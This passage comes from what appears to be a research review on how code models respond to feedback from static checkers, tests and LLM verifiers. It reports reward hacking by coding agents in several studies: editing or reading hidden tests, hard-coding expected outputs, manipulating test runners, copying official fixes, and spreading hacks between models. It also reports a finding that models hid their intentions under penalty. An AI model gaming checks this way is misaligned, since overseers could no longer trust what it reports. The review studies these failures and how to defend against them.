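### What the pass-or-fail analysis leaves out

Moya and colleagues assume no false alarms, but static checkers often reject secure code, as CodeQL did in Le and colleagues' tests. Training on these false alarms pushes the model away from some correct programs, so correctness can fall even if the checker accepts no more wrong programs than before. The theorems also describe smooth, exact updates, whereas real training takes finite steps based on samples.

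The analysis also leaves out written feedback. A reason for rejection can change the model's next attempt without changing what the checker accepts, and its effect depends on what it contains. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) found that small code models often fixed undefined names and syntax errors, where the message identified the fault, but fixed far fewer logic errors, where the message gave only the expected and actual results. A reason could therefore lower *q* if it mainly helps with repairs, or raise it if it mainly reveals what the checker looks for.

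The checker also stays fixed, whereas in practice developers add rules or hidden checks and the model then adapts to the changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by OpenAI researchers that penalizing a model for writing down bad reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat.

### Revision without training

A model can also favour accepted errors without any change to its weights. In plain retrying, the simplest case to compare with training, the model makes independent attempts at one task until the checker accepts one. This doesn't change *q*. If each attempt has a 0.36 chance of being correct and a 0.04 chance of being an accepted error, allowing up to three attempts raises these chances to about 0.71 and 0.08. Both nearly double, and one accepted program in ten is still wrong.

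Across many tasks, though, retrying can raise the overall share of accepted code that is wrong. Easy tasks finish early, so hard tasks get more of the attempts, and on those wrong code may be more likely to pass than correct code. A false acceptance also stops refinement before the model has fixed the fault, as *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) warns in a case study of programs that draw diagrams.

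Choosing the attempt with the highest score is different, because the scores themselves can favour errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied models that train on their own judgments of their answers and showed that those judgments do not reliably indicate whether the answers are correct. According to Zhang, Zhou found the same score inflation when a system picked the best-scoring of several answers without any training.

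When a model revises its work in response to feedback, each attempt depends on the last reply, so *q* can rise or fall. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with college application essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. GPT-3.5 acted as both the judge, which returned scores and written comments, and the author, which revised each essay five times. Human raters used the same scoring guide as the judge.

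The judge's scores rose well above the human raters' scores, which fell at the last revision. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, stayed close to the human raters. The gap was also not statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Pan and colleagues suggest that the shared history led both to misread the scoring guide in the same way. This can't happen with a static checker, because it has no conversation to share. Every judge in the study gave written comments, so the experiment doesn't show whether the comments made the problem worse. GPT-4 showed a milder version of the effect.

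In another early study, *Honesty to Subterfuge*, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini began to game their tasks after repeatedly reflecting on earlier attempts within a conversation, again with no change to their weights.

Such a shortcut normally ends with the conversation unless the system saves it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that rewrote its own prompt. One revision raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change. The new wording could then affect every later task, much as a change to the weights would, although a person could at least read and undo it.

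More recent systems have the same problem on much larger programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones throughout the search. In the worst cases, the gap often widened as the agents made more revisions. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average. This is compatible with Rogero's conclusion in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, because a model can cheat less often but more elaborately.

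## What code models do with static-analysis findings

Models act on a static checker's findings. In experiments by Lunghi and colleagues, most ways of passing findings to a model produced many more working programs that the checkers accepted. Independent judgments of the same programs showed much smaller gains in security, and often none.

### Five ways to use a report

The study covers three models: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Each wrote Python programs for three benchmarks that measure security without the two checkers that supplied the feedback. SecEvalPlus (140 tasks) uses security tests, and BaxBench (84 tasks) starts each web application and attacks it. RiskyPy (73 tasks) contains only tasks whose solutions tend to trigger findings, and a language model judges whether someone could exploit each program. Its judgments are independent of the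 checkers but noisy. Two experts who labelled 50 RiskyPy programs agreed on only 33, and the judging model gave the same label on 28 of those.

| Method | Checker | What reaches the model | How the code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | none | its own critique | the model rewrites the program |
| PromSec | Bandit | nothing from the report | the model rewrites the program to match an altered graph of it |
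| Comment | Semgrep | the message, as a comment in the code | the software deletes the flagged part and the model continues |
| Steering | Semgrep | rule, type of weakness, message and advice | the same |
| FDSP | Bandit | the report | the model proposes and applies several fixes |

The methods differ in many ways besides how much detail they give the model, which seems to range from none to full. Two interrupt the model as it writes, and the others revise finished programs. They also use different checkers. In Steering, GPT-5.2 wrote the advice for each rule beforehand, so the advice isn't part of Semgrep's report. PromSec did badly (with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, only 1.4% of its RiskyPy programs worked), but we can't attribute that to the missing report because PromSec also rewrites code from an altered graph.

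Comment and Steering are the two most similar methods. With DeepSeek on RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of programs that worked and were secure by 11.9 percentage points, while Comment lowered it by 6.8 points, a change that was not statistically significant. Neither made a significant difference with the Qwen models. This is weak evidence that advice helps a capable model repair faults, because the two methods also differ in where they put the message and how much code they delete.

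### More accepted programs, few more secure ones

The table shows how much each method changed the results on RiskyPy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without feedback. "Clean" means the program works and neither checker flags it. "Secure" means it works and the judge rates it safe. FDSP appears twice because Lunghi and colleagues also ran it with Semgrep.

| Method | Qwen 14B: clean | Qwen 14B: secure | Qwen 72B: clean | Qwen 72B: secure | DeepSeek: clean | DeepSeek: secure |
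|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | +24.7 | 0.0 | +28.8 | +0.5 | +12.3 | −6.8 |
| Steering | +21.9 | −2.7 | +25.1 | −4.1 | +47.0 | +11.9 |
| FDSP (Bandit) | +27.4 | −4.1 | +27.9 | −4.1 | +43.8 | +13.7 |
| FDSP (Semgrep) | +28.8 | −4.1 | +29.7 | −4.6 | +48.4 | +9.1 |

All 12 increases in clean programs are statistically significant, but only two of the 12 changes in secure programs are significant gains, both for DeepSeek (11.9 and 13.7 points). A noisy judge makes real gains harder to detect, but noise can't fully explain the difference, because seven of the 12 estimates for secure programs are negative.

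Much of this gap probably comes from false alarms rather than evasion. Without feedback, 52.5% of DeepSeek's programs worked and were secure, but only 10.0% worked and were clean, so at least 42.5% were working, secure programs that a checker had flagged. Clearing those findings makes a program clean without making it safer, which alone could account for most of the 47-point rise under Steering.

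Broken programs are another part of the explanation. Steering raised the share of programs that the judge considered safe with all three models. With Qwen2.5-72B, that share rose from 42.0% to 56.6%, but the share of programs that worked fell from 82.6% to 62.6%, which cancelled the benefit.

DeepSeek also gained 11.0 points from Self-Refine, which uses no checker, so reviewing the code again without findings may bring much of the same improvement. But Self-Refine produced 18.3 times as much output as the unguided model, compared with 1.7 times for steering.

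### How many findings the models solved

For Steering, Lunghi and colleagues also traced what happened to each finding. The table pools all three benchmarks and counts each rule once per program.

| Model | Cases | Solved | Silenced | Broke | Did nothing | Already broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 106 | 0.9% | 8.5% | 22.6% | 56.6% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 320 | 4.7% | 6.2% | 15.9% | 63.8% | 9.4% |
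| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 354 | 18.1% | 7.9% | 9.0% | 62.1% | 2.8% |

On RiskyPy alone, the models solved 1.5%, 6.5% and 25.0% of cases respectively, and broke 21.2%, 16.9% and 5.5%. In another 8.6% to 12.1% of cases, the code cleared the finding but remained insecure. This share varied much less between models than the solved and broken shares did, so the stronger models differed mainly in solving more cases and breaking fewer.

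Lunghi and colleagues caution that the flagged weakness in a "silenced" case was not necessarily hidden, and the breakdown by rule supports this. Of the 57 silenced cases, 34 come from a single rule, which calls for replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one. That replacement fixes the flagged weakness, so many of these programs were probably insecure for some other reason.

The amount of rewriting a fix requires also affects the outcome. Replacing the XML parser is a local change, and DeepSeek solved 30 of 99 such cases and broke two. Removing `eval` usually means restructuring the code around it. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 of these cases and broke none, whereas Qwen2.5-72B solved two of 63 and broke 23. Many cases come from the same tasks or from repeated runs, so they are not independent, but these differences are large.

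### When a finding conflicts with the task

A model can also act on a finding that it should ignore. BaxBench requires each server to accept connections from outside its container so that the tests can reach it, but one Semgrep rule flags this setting. Under steering, the models were told to follow the advice only if it did not conflict with the task, but they removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the original program worked. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance.

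With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that the benchmark attacked successfully fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share of working applications also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. Some of the apparent security gain may therefore come from broken applications, since an unreachable server is hard to attack. The outcome labels also hide some of this damage. Only 38 cases are labeled "broke" because a case counts as "did nothing" whenever the original program was already secure, even if the revision broke it.

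Models don't always remove the behaviour that a finding flags. Many RiskyPy tasks require a program that opens web addresses supplied by the user. Another Semgrep rule flags this, and DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of those cases.

As one remedy, Lunghi and colleagues suggest letting the model either fix a finding or explain why the task needs the flagged behaviour. The model could then wrongly dismiss real findings. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that first decides whether a warning is genuine and suppresses it if not. A manual check of the agent's decisions on 291 warnings found 24 errors, 19 of which were dismissals of valid warnings. In nine of the 24, the checker's rule was poorly documented or imprecise, so clearer explanations might have prevented some of these errors.

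### What the checkers miss

Feedback can only help with faults that the checker reports. On SecEvalPlus, between 62.0% and 87.3% of the working programs were insecure. The checkers flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs, so even perfectly repairing every flagged program would have left nearly all of the others insecure. No method significantly increased the share of programs that were both working and secure on this benchmark.

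A finding may be a poor indicator of risk, even where the checkers flag plenty of code. On BaxBench, attacks succeeded against 38.6% of DeepSeek's flagged working applications and 41.0% of all its working applications.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared Semgrep and CodeQL with human reviewers on 1,080 programs by GPT-4o. The reviewers looked for one specified weakness in each program and considered 61% secure. Semgrep passed 60% and CodeQL 80%. Semgrep's total was close to the reviewers', but its results matched theirs on only 65% of programs. CodeQL's matched on 61%, which is no better than calling every program secure.

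| Checker | Insecure programs it flagged | Flagged programs that were insecure |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both agree | 30% | 76% |

CodeQL's 34% is almost identical to the 33.6% that Le and colleagues found with newer models and a different benchmark. (Some of the apparent false alarms could be correct findings about weaknesses that the reviewers weren't looking for.)

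Checkers can also disagree about the same program. In their position paper *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) give an example in which Bandit flagged a program that could let an attacker run arbitrary code, while CodeQL reported nothing. They hypothesize that many published security gains may come from avoiding the code patterns that checkers look for. The false alarms and broken programs in the RiskyPy results show how a similar pattern can arise without evasion.

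### Other feedback, and no feedback

Le and colleagues compared CodeQL with three other sources of written feedback in the same repair loop, in which GPT-5.4 mini wrote solutions to 119 tasks and revised them over five rounds. The first was a language model that read and judged the code. The second, "attacker-only", was a model that wrote security tests and their expected results. The third was their own system, FALCON, in which one model writes attacks, the software runs them, and a separate verifier examines what the program did. Hidden tests then measured whether each program both worked and was secure.

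| Feedback | Change in programs the source accepted | Change in programs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Model reading the code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| Attacker-only | +11.8 | −1.7 |

Findings from a static checker don't have to lead to evasion. CodeQL's gain of about eight programs was small but real. The model that read the code accepted many more programs after revision, but the revisions brought no benefit on the hidden tests.

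False alarms may explain part of this difference. In a separate test, models that judged source code flagged 37% to 51% of secure cases, compared with 18% for CodeQL and under 3% for FALCON's verifier. All four sources gave the coding model something to act on, so the comparison tests the quality of feedback more than its level of detail.

Repeated revision can also make secure code less secure when no checker gives feedback. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten secure programs in C and Java. GPT-4o revised each one ten times in response to four kinds of request. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds, and the average total number of vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three.

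In Shukla and colleagues' study, requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124, vague requests for improvement to 67 and requests for better security to 38. Even the security requests introduced new faults, often through misused cryptography. The model was never given any static-analysis findings, so these faults can't be a response to a checker. A fair test of the effect of findings therefore needs a comparison group that revises its code equally often without them.

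### When the checker supplies the reward

Training on a checker's verdicts can make a model's code less secure even if the model never reads a finding. Le and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with GRPO, weighting unit tests and a security reward equally. They compared security rewards, including Yao and colleagues' static checker, a learned model that scores security, and FALCON. The table shows the share of programs on held-out tasks that both worked and were secure.

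| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Static checker | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| Learned scorer | 29.46% | 54.50% |
| Static checker and learned scorer | 38.01% | 56.89% |
| FALCON | 49.27% | 68.70% |
| FALCON and static checker | 57.25% | 70.87% |
| FALCON and learned scorer | 51.95% | 77.26% |

The training reward rose in every case, but with the static checker or the learned scorer alone, the 3B model's held-out results eventually fell while its reward kept rising. The pass-or-fail model of acceptance and accepted errors predicts this divergence. Combining the two weak rewards didn't help, but adding FALCON to either one did. The static checker therefore still provided useful information, which the model could use once another reward penalized programs that failed under attack.

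The length penalty against empty code in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* is part of a system called SecCoderX. A learned detector gives a program 2 points if it finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length reward compares the program with what the same model wrote before training:

- 1 point if the new program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer
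- −0.5 points if it is between 30% and 50% shorter
- −2 points for any larger change

A further term multiplies the security reward *v* by the length reward *l* and by 1 + *s*, where *s* measures how similar the two programs' syntax trees are on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving aside a small reward for formatting, the total is

*v* + *l* + *vl*(1 + *s*)

An empty program has *v* = 2, *l* = −2 and *s* = 0, so it scores −4. An insecure program of normal length scores 1, and a secure one with an almost unchanged structure scores nearly 7. Empty code therefore scores lowest of the three, but a program could lose some of its function while keeping its length and structure.

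For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average share of safe programs rose from 47.6% to 54.0%, while the functionality score fell from 57.3% to 56.3%. A combined score, which weights safe programs by how well they work, rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. On CWEval, the benchmark that runs the code, Qwen's combined score rose less, from 32.9% to 34.3%, and CodeLlama-7B's fell slightly, from 19.0% to 18.1%.

Removing the syntax-tree comparison lowered functionality by 5.6 points and raised safety by 2.0 points, which suggests that the comparison discourages fixes that break the program. Removing the length reward reduced safety by 5.7 points. According to the paper, the length limit keeps the model searching for small repairs.

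Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used Bandit's findings directly in the reward, which was weighted 40% for security and 60% for functionality. To help a weak model get started, the functionality part gave partial credit for code that parsed, ran and printed something. But their pilot had only 20 test prompts, and Bandit found nothing wrong with any of the resulting programs, so we can't tell from the pilot whether the security reward changed the model's behaviour.

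The pilot shows how easily broken code gets credit for security. Depending on the model version, between 40% and 85% of the programs did not parse, yet all of them counted as clean. The average total reward was 0.40 or 0.41, almost exactly what a program earned for having no findings.

### Does a more detailed finding help?

No published experiment appears to vary only the detail in a static-analysis finding and then use an independent oracle to count repaired, silenced and broken programs. Several experiments come close to this design, and most of them suggest more repair.

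*Code Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Model using Context-Aware Prompt Tuning* (2024) asked GitHub Copilot to repair vulnerable code with different amounts of information. Copilot succeeded in 15% of cases when the prompt did not mention security, 20% when told that a vulnerability existed, and 31% when told the type of weakness. This is the clearest comparison of levels of detail, but the researchers supplied the information and it was correct, whereas a real checker would sometimes have reported a fault that wasn't there.

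In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), models received either CodeQL's raw message or a model-written explanation of it. The explanations helped only models that could explain the problem well. In one case involving unsafe file paths, the raw message led to superficial changes and the explanation to a more reliable repair. A short message can therefore result in a superficial fix simply because the model doesn't understand the fault.

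Firouzi and Ghafari found a similar pattern in the critiques that GPT-4o wrote of its own code. After specific critiques, 64% of programs were secure, compared with 56% after general ones. However, GPT-4o itself determined how specific each critique was, and it may have written better critiques for problems it could already solve.

In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (2026), Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues gave four older models findings from the static checker Infer, including the type of fault, its severity, an explanation and the line. The models cleared about 77% of the findings in up to six rounds. Llama 3 70B cleared 39 of 44, although it had recognised only five of 25 faults without a report.

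Infer also decided which findings counted as cleared, so the models may have cleared some by silencing the warning or breaking the program. Infer also seems to have missed some repairs. Dolcetti and colleagues examined the 39 findings that remained and found only one real fault. At most 20 of the original findings had been false alarms, so in at least 18 cases the models had apparently repaired the fault and Infer still reported it.

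The best-controlled comparison used security tests instead of static-analysis findings. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave models identical starting programs and varied only which test failures the models received and in what format. One version sent the full logs of every failure. The other sent at most two failures, security failures first, and described the property each one tested. Hidden tests checked the results.

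The model repaired 83 programs and broke three correct ones when given full logs, and it repaired 80 and broke none when given structured reports. Across 465 paired runs, each format did better in six and the other 453 were ties. Many of these had to be ties, because 213 of the starting programs passed every visible test and the model received no feedback on them. Among the other 252, the format changed the outcome only 12 times. The study had just 31 tasks and no version that returned only "rejected", so it shows that the two kinds of explanation work about equally well, but not how either compares with giving no explanation.

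It also shows that the same feedback can produce both more repairs and more accepted errors. Without feedback, 213 programs passed the visible tests, and 12 of those failed the hidden ones. With structured reports, 360 passed and 50 of those failed. The number of correct accepted programs rose from 201 to 310, but the share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose, from 5.6% to 13.9%.

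## Test feedback and cheating by coding agents

Ordinary test suites also provide evidence on feedback and evasion, since they are imperfect automatic judges, like static checkers. Coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files, often submit code to the same tests many times and usually get a detailed report of each failure. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats reward hacking as a special case of an accepted error, in which the agent actively exploits a leak or weakness.

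### How tests differ from static checks

A test suite runs the submitted program, so the program can interfere with the test run and make a failure look like a pass. The program can't do this to a static checker, which only reads the code. But tests require the program to do something, so an empty program fails them.

Tests also give different feedback from static checkers. A failed test often shows the input, the expected output and what the program returned, which is close to one of Angluin's counterexamples. It also gives away part of the answer, because a program can hard-code the expected output for that input. A static finding rarely includes anything comparable. Rates of cheating on tests are therefore a poor guide to rates of evading static checkers, but the experiments can still show how repeated attempts and failure reports change a model's behaviour.

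### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the correct output is 2, the altered test requires 3. The prompt told agents to follow the instructions, so any pass counts as cheating. The benchmark has 349 software-repair tasks and 103 programming-contest tasks, each in two versions. One version changes a single expected result, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

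GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks with a changed result and 54% of those with a contradictory test, but only 2.9% of the contest tasks with a changed result. Zhong and colleagues then varied the agents' access to the tests in the repair tasks:

- With full access, agents could read and edit the test files. This was the default.
- With read-only access, they could no longer pass by editing the tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly in that way, but other shortcuts still worked. Performance on the original, solvable tasks recovered from the drop that hiding the tests had caused.
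- With hidden tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks.

Repeated submissions had a smaller effect. Agents could submit up to ten times and received a report of the failed tests after each attempt. Averaged over the models, this raised the pass rate on the original repair tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. The two increases come from different tasks, so we can't subtract one from the other. If one task in 20 had a faulty test and these rates carried over, then for every 100 tasks, repeated submissions would add about 2.9 passes on tasks with sound tests and 0.25 on tasks with faulty ones. Some passes on the original tasks were also cheats, so the first figure includes some cheating. The experiment changed the number of attempts and the amount of feedback together, so it can't show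 which caused the extra cheating.

Instructions reduced cheating much more on some tasks than on others. On contest tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1% with one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The wording did not significantly affect performance on the original contest tasks. On repair tasks, the stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%. Also letting the agent end the task by flagging it for a person lowered the rate to 9%. The same option reduced o3's rate from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

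A static checker's false alarm can put a model in a similar position, because the task requires something the checker rejects. Giving the model an honest way to stop may then prevent more evasion than changing the error message. This supports Lunghi and colleagues' suggestion that a model should be able to explain why it has kept the flagged behaviour.

### Failure reports and a known shortcut

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied how models behave after seeing another model's shortcut. They trained two small open-weight models on synthetic documents about test environments, then used reinforcement learning with a test runner that submitted code could manipulate. Both models learned to make failing programs pass. Hu and colleagues then showed the two models' programs to 14 other models without this training.

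Each of these models received three, five or ten programs written for other tasks, with a note that each had passed the automated grader. The model then had to solve a difficult contest problem. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a confirmed hack if it contained one of three known methods of manipulating the test run, passed the ordinary runner, and failed a stricter runner that blocked all three methods. They inspected 400 of these cases by hand and found that all were labeled correctly.

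In one experiment, the model had a single attempt. In another, it received the failure report whenever its program failed and could revise the program for up to eight rounds. The table shows some results for ten example programs from one of the two trained models.

| Model | Hacks on a single attempt | Hacks after failure reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
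| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 59.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |

Several models that had rarely cheated on the first attempt did so after receiving failure reports. But the two columns have different denominators. The first gives the share of all submissions that were hacks. The second gives the share of problems with a failed first submission on which the model hacked at least once during the feedback rounds.

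This explains the odd result for Claude Opus 4.7. A hack passes the tests, so the problems it hacked on the first attempt never reached the feedback stage. That left at most about 25 of the 163 problems in each run, and the 17.9% is the rate among those. For a model that seldom hacks at first, the second column makes hacking look more common than it is across all tasks. If a model fails 40 of 163 problems at first and then hacks ten of them, the reported rate is 25%, but those ten are only 6% of all the problems.

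More attempts also mean more chances to hack. If GPT-5.5 had a 0.4% chance of hacking on each of eight independent attempts, it would hack at least once on about 3% of problems. The observed 24.9% is much higher, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain it. But the problems it initially failed are harder than average, and its hacking rate varied widely between runs.

### Feedback without the shortcut

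A second experiment by Hu and colleagues separates feedback from exposure more clearly. One model wrote a plan in ordinary language, and another wrote the code. The planner was either one of the models trained to hack or a clean model without that training. In the simplest version, the coder had one attempt, while in another it kept the same plan but received failure reports and could make up to 16 attempts. Each percentage here is the number of problems on which the coder submitted at least one confirmed hack, divided by the total of 163 problems.

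| Coder | Clean plan, one attempt | Clean plan, feedback | Hacking planner, one attempt | Hacking planner, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 0.6% | 13.3% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 15.1% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.9% |

With this hacking planner, all 13 coders hacked more often when they received feedback. With the clean planner, no coder's rate exceeded 1.0%, even in a third version where the planner also revised its plan after each failure. (GPT-5.5 did not take part because filters on its interface prevented testing at scale.) Failure reports therefore rarely led a coder to invent one of the three hacks, but more attempts with failure reports made coders more likely to use a hack that the planner had suggested.

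This result doesn't show that feedback alone is safe, because the count leaves out other shortcuts, such as writing the expected answers into the program. The coders could see the test cases, and the stricter runner used the same cases, so it would accept such a program. Zhong and colleagues counted any way of passing, and their models often cheated without an example to copy. Their tasks also had no honest solution. Neither experiment by Hu and colleagues included repeated attempts in which the coder was told only "failed", so they don't show what the details in the reports contributed.

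### How accepted hacks spread

A system that reuses accepted programs can supply the examples itself. Hu and colleagues studied chains in which each model learned from programs that the previous model had got past the tests. Suppose each model sees *k* programs. Let *θ* be its chance of producing a hack when exactly one of them is a hack, and *u* its chance of passing when none is. If models never hack without seeing an example, a small share of hacks among the passing programs is multiplied at each step by roughly

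*R* = *kθ*/*u*

The share grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if *R* is below 1. Solving tasks honestly therefore protects against hacks, because it shows the next model more sound programs.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, the estimate was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked program included comments justifying the hack, and below 1 when it didn't. The comments became more common and more persuasive along the chain. When Hu and colleagues mixed in programs that had passed the stricter runner, the hacks declined once those programs made up about 53% of the candidates, close to the threshold the formula predicts.

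Evolutionary search also uses successful programs as starting points for later attempts. An error that the checker misses could spread to those attempts, even if no rejection message revealed the checker's weakness.

### Returning a reviewer's objections

Hu and colleagues also tested a separate verifier, a language model that read each program after it had passed the tests. If the verifier rejected the program, its review went back as feedback and the coder could try again, with up to four rejections per problem. The coders worked with a hacking planner throughout.

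All 13 verifiers reduced the share of problems that ended with a delivered hack, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero. But even these verifiers rejected some genuine solutions. Each such rejection counted as an error, even if the coder later delivered a program that the verifier accepted. The final success rate may therefore fall less than the rate of wrong rejections suggests.

The verifier read the code without running it, so this experiment is closer to static checking than Hu and colleagues' other experiments. If the coders learned to evade the verifier from its explanations, they didn't do so often enough to cancel the benefit of having it. That is encouraging, but four rejections give a coder little opportunity to learn a verifier's weaknesses. The experiment also had no version that withheld the review, so we can't tell whether the explanations themselves helped.

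The formula for chains also shows how selective a verifier has to be. If it accepts hacks with probability *a* and other passing programs with probability *b*, it multiplies *R* by *a*/*b*. With an *R* of 3.40, the share of hacks shrinks only if the verifier accepts hacks less than about 29% as often as other passing programs. A verifier that rejects both equally often leaves *R* unchanged, however strict it is.

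In an experiment without the feedback loop, telling verifiers that a program had passed all its tests made most of them accept more hacks.

### When better tests help

In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to build 30 complete programs, with reference versions ranging from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines. The hidden tests combine features that the visible tests mostly check separately. At the 90th percentile, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

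In one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also wrote a program that had memorised the answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search discarded the compiler and selected the second program because it used only the visible score.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed when combined. In one database program, the agent passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The visible tests missed these errors, but the errors may come from incomplete work, so the gap between the two pass rates doesn't directly measure intentional cheating.

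Zhao and colleagues then added visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. The researchers suggest that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks a signal to do it, and can widen the gap when combining the features is too hard for the agent.

### Cheating in runs that passed

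Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for cheating in 3,810 passing runs across five benchmarks. Language models judged each run from a record of the agent's actions. A run counted as a confirmed violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used an illegitimate method and had affected the grade or tried to. Other passes could be "unearned" without being violations, for example because the tests missed a requirement. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31. The automated judgment matched theirs on all 31.

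The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks:

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Rates rose steeply and then fell in the two newest models. On the other four benchmarks, no model exceeded 13%.

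Luo and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a measure of the models' character. They did not equalize the configurations, so some agents may have had access to a project's history or the internet that others lacked. Most violations involved finding an existing solution, which depends on such access. The newest models also passed fewer tasks, and the comparison excludes tasks that a model fails. That explains only a small part of the fall in Fable's violation rate, since Fable 5 still had violations on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. But a change in access could explain some or all of the rest.

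Most of these cases are weak evidence about rejection messages, because the agent did not need one to find a solution. In a more relevant case, the user had revealed the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent then invented a constant for its calculation, and its only justification was that the result began with those characters. The agent could match the partial answer without doing the intended work. A finding that names a fault reveals much less, but a message that includes part of the expected output carries a similar risk.

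### Closing more than the recorded route

Luo and colleagues also repaired three tasks, and their results show why blocking only the method an agent was caught using isn't enough. They call a single way to reach protected information a route, and all the ways to reach it the channel.

In the first task, an agent had copied the official fix from the project's history. One of the task's settings also exposed the fix, but the software that ran the task ignored that setting, so editing it would have had no effect. Repairing the task required removing the fix from the environment the agent used.

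In the second, three models had found the same reference material in different places online. Blocking individual addresses would have left others open, so the repair cut off external network access. Each model then had three new attempts, of which only one passed, and the judges found it legitimate. The task was still solvable, but much harder than the earlier scores had suggested.

In the third case, the first repair blocked the recorded route, and replaying the agent's original commands no longer revealed anything. But the replay tested only that route. A readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After Luo and colleagues removed the copy, a further set of attempts produced one legitimate pass and no access to the protected material.

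No new attempt reached protected information after the final repairs, but this covers only three tasks and a small number of attempts.

The Qwen Team removed later changes from project histories and disabled internet access where a task did not need it, but agents still found existing solutions in 4.3% of training runs. Those runs passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team then filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests and monitored the agents' actions as well as their results. With both measures, the share of tasks agents resolved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three benchmarks, while the share they resolved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

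## Learned malware evasion against fixed detectors

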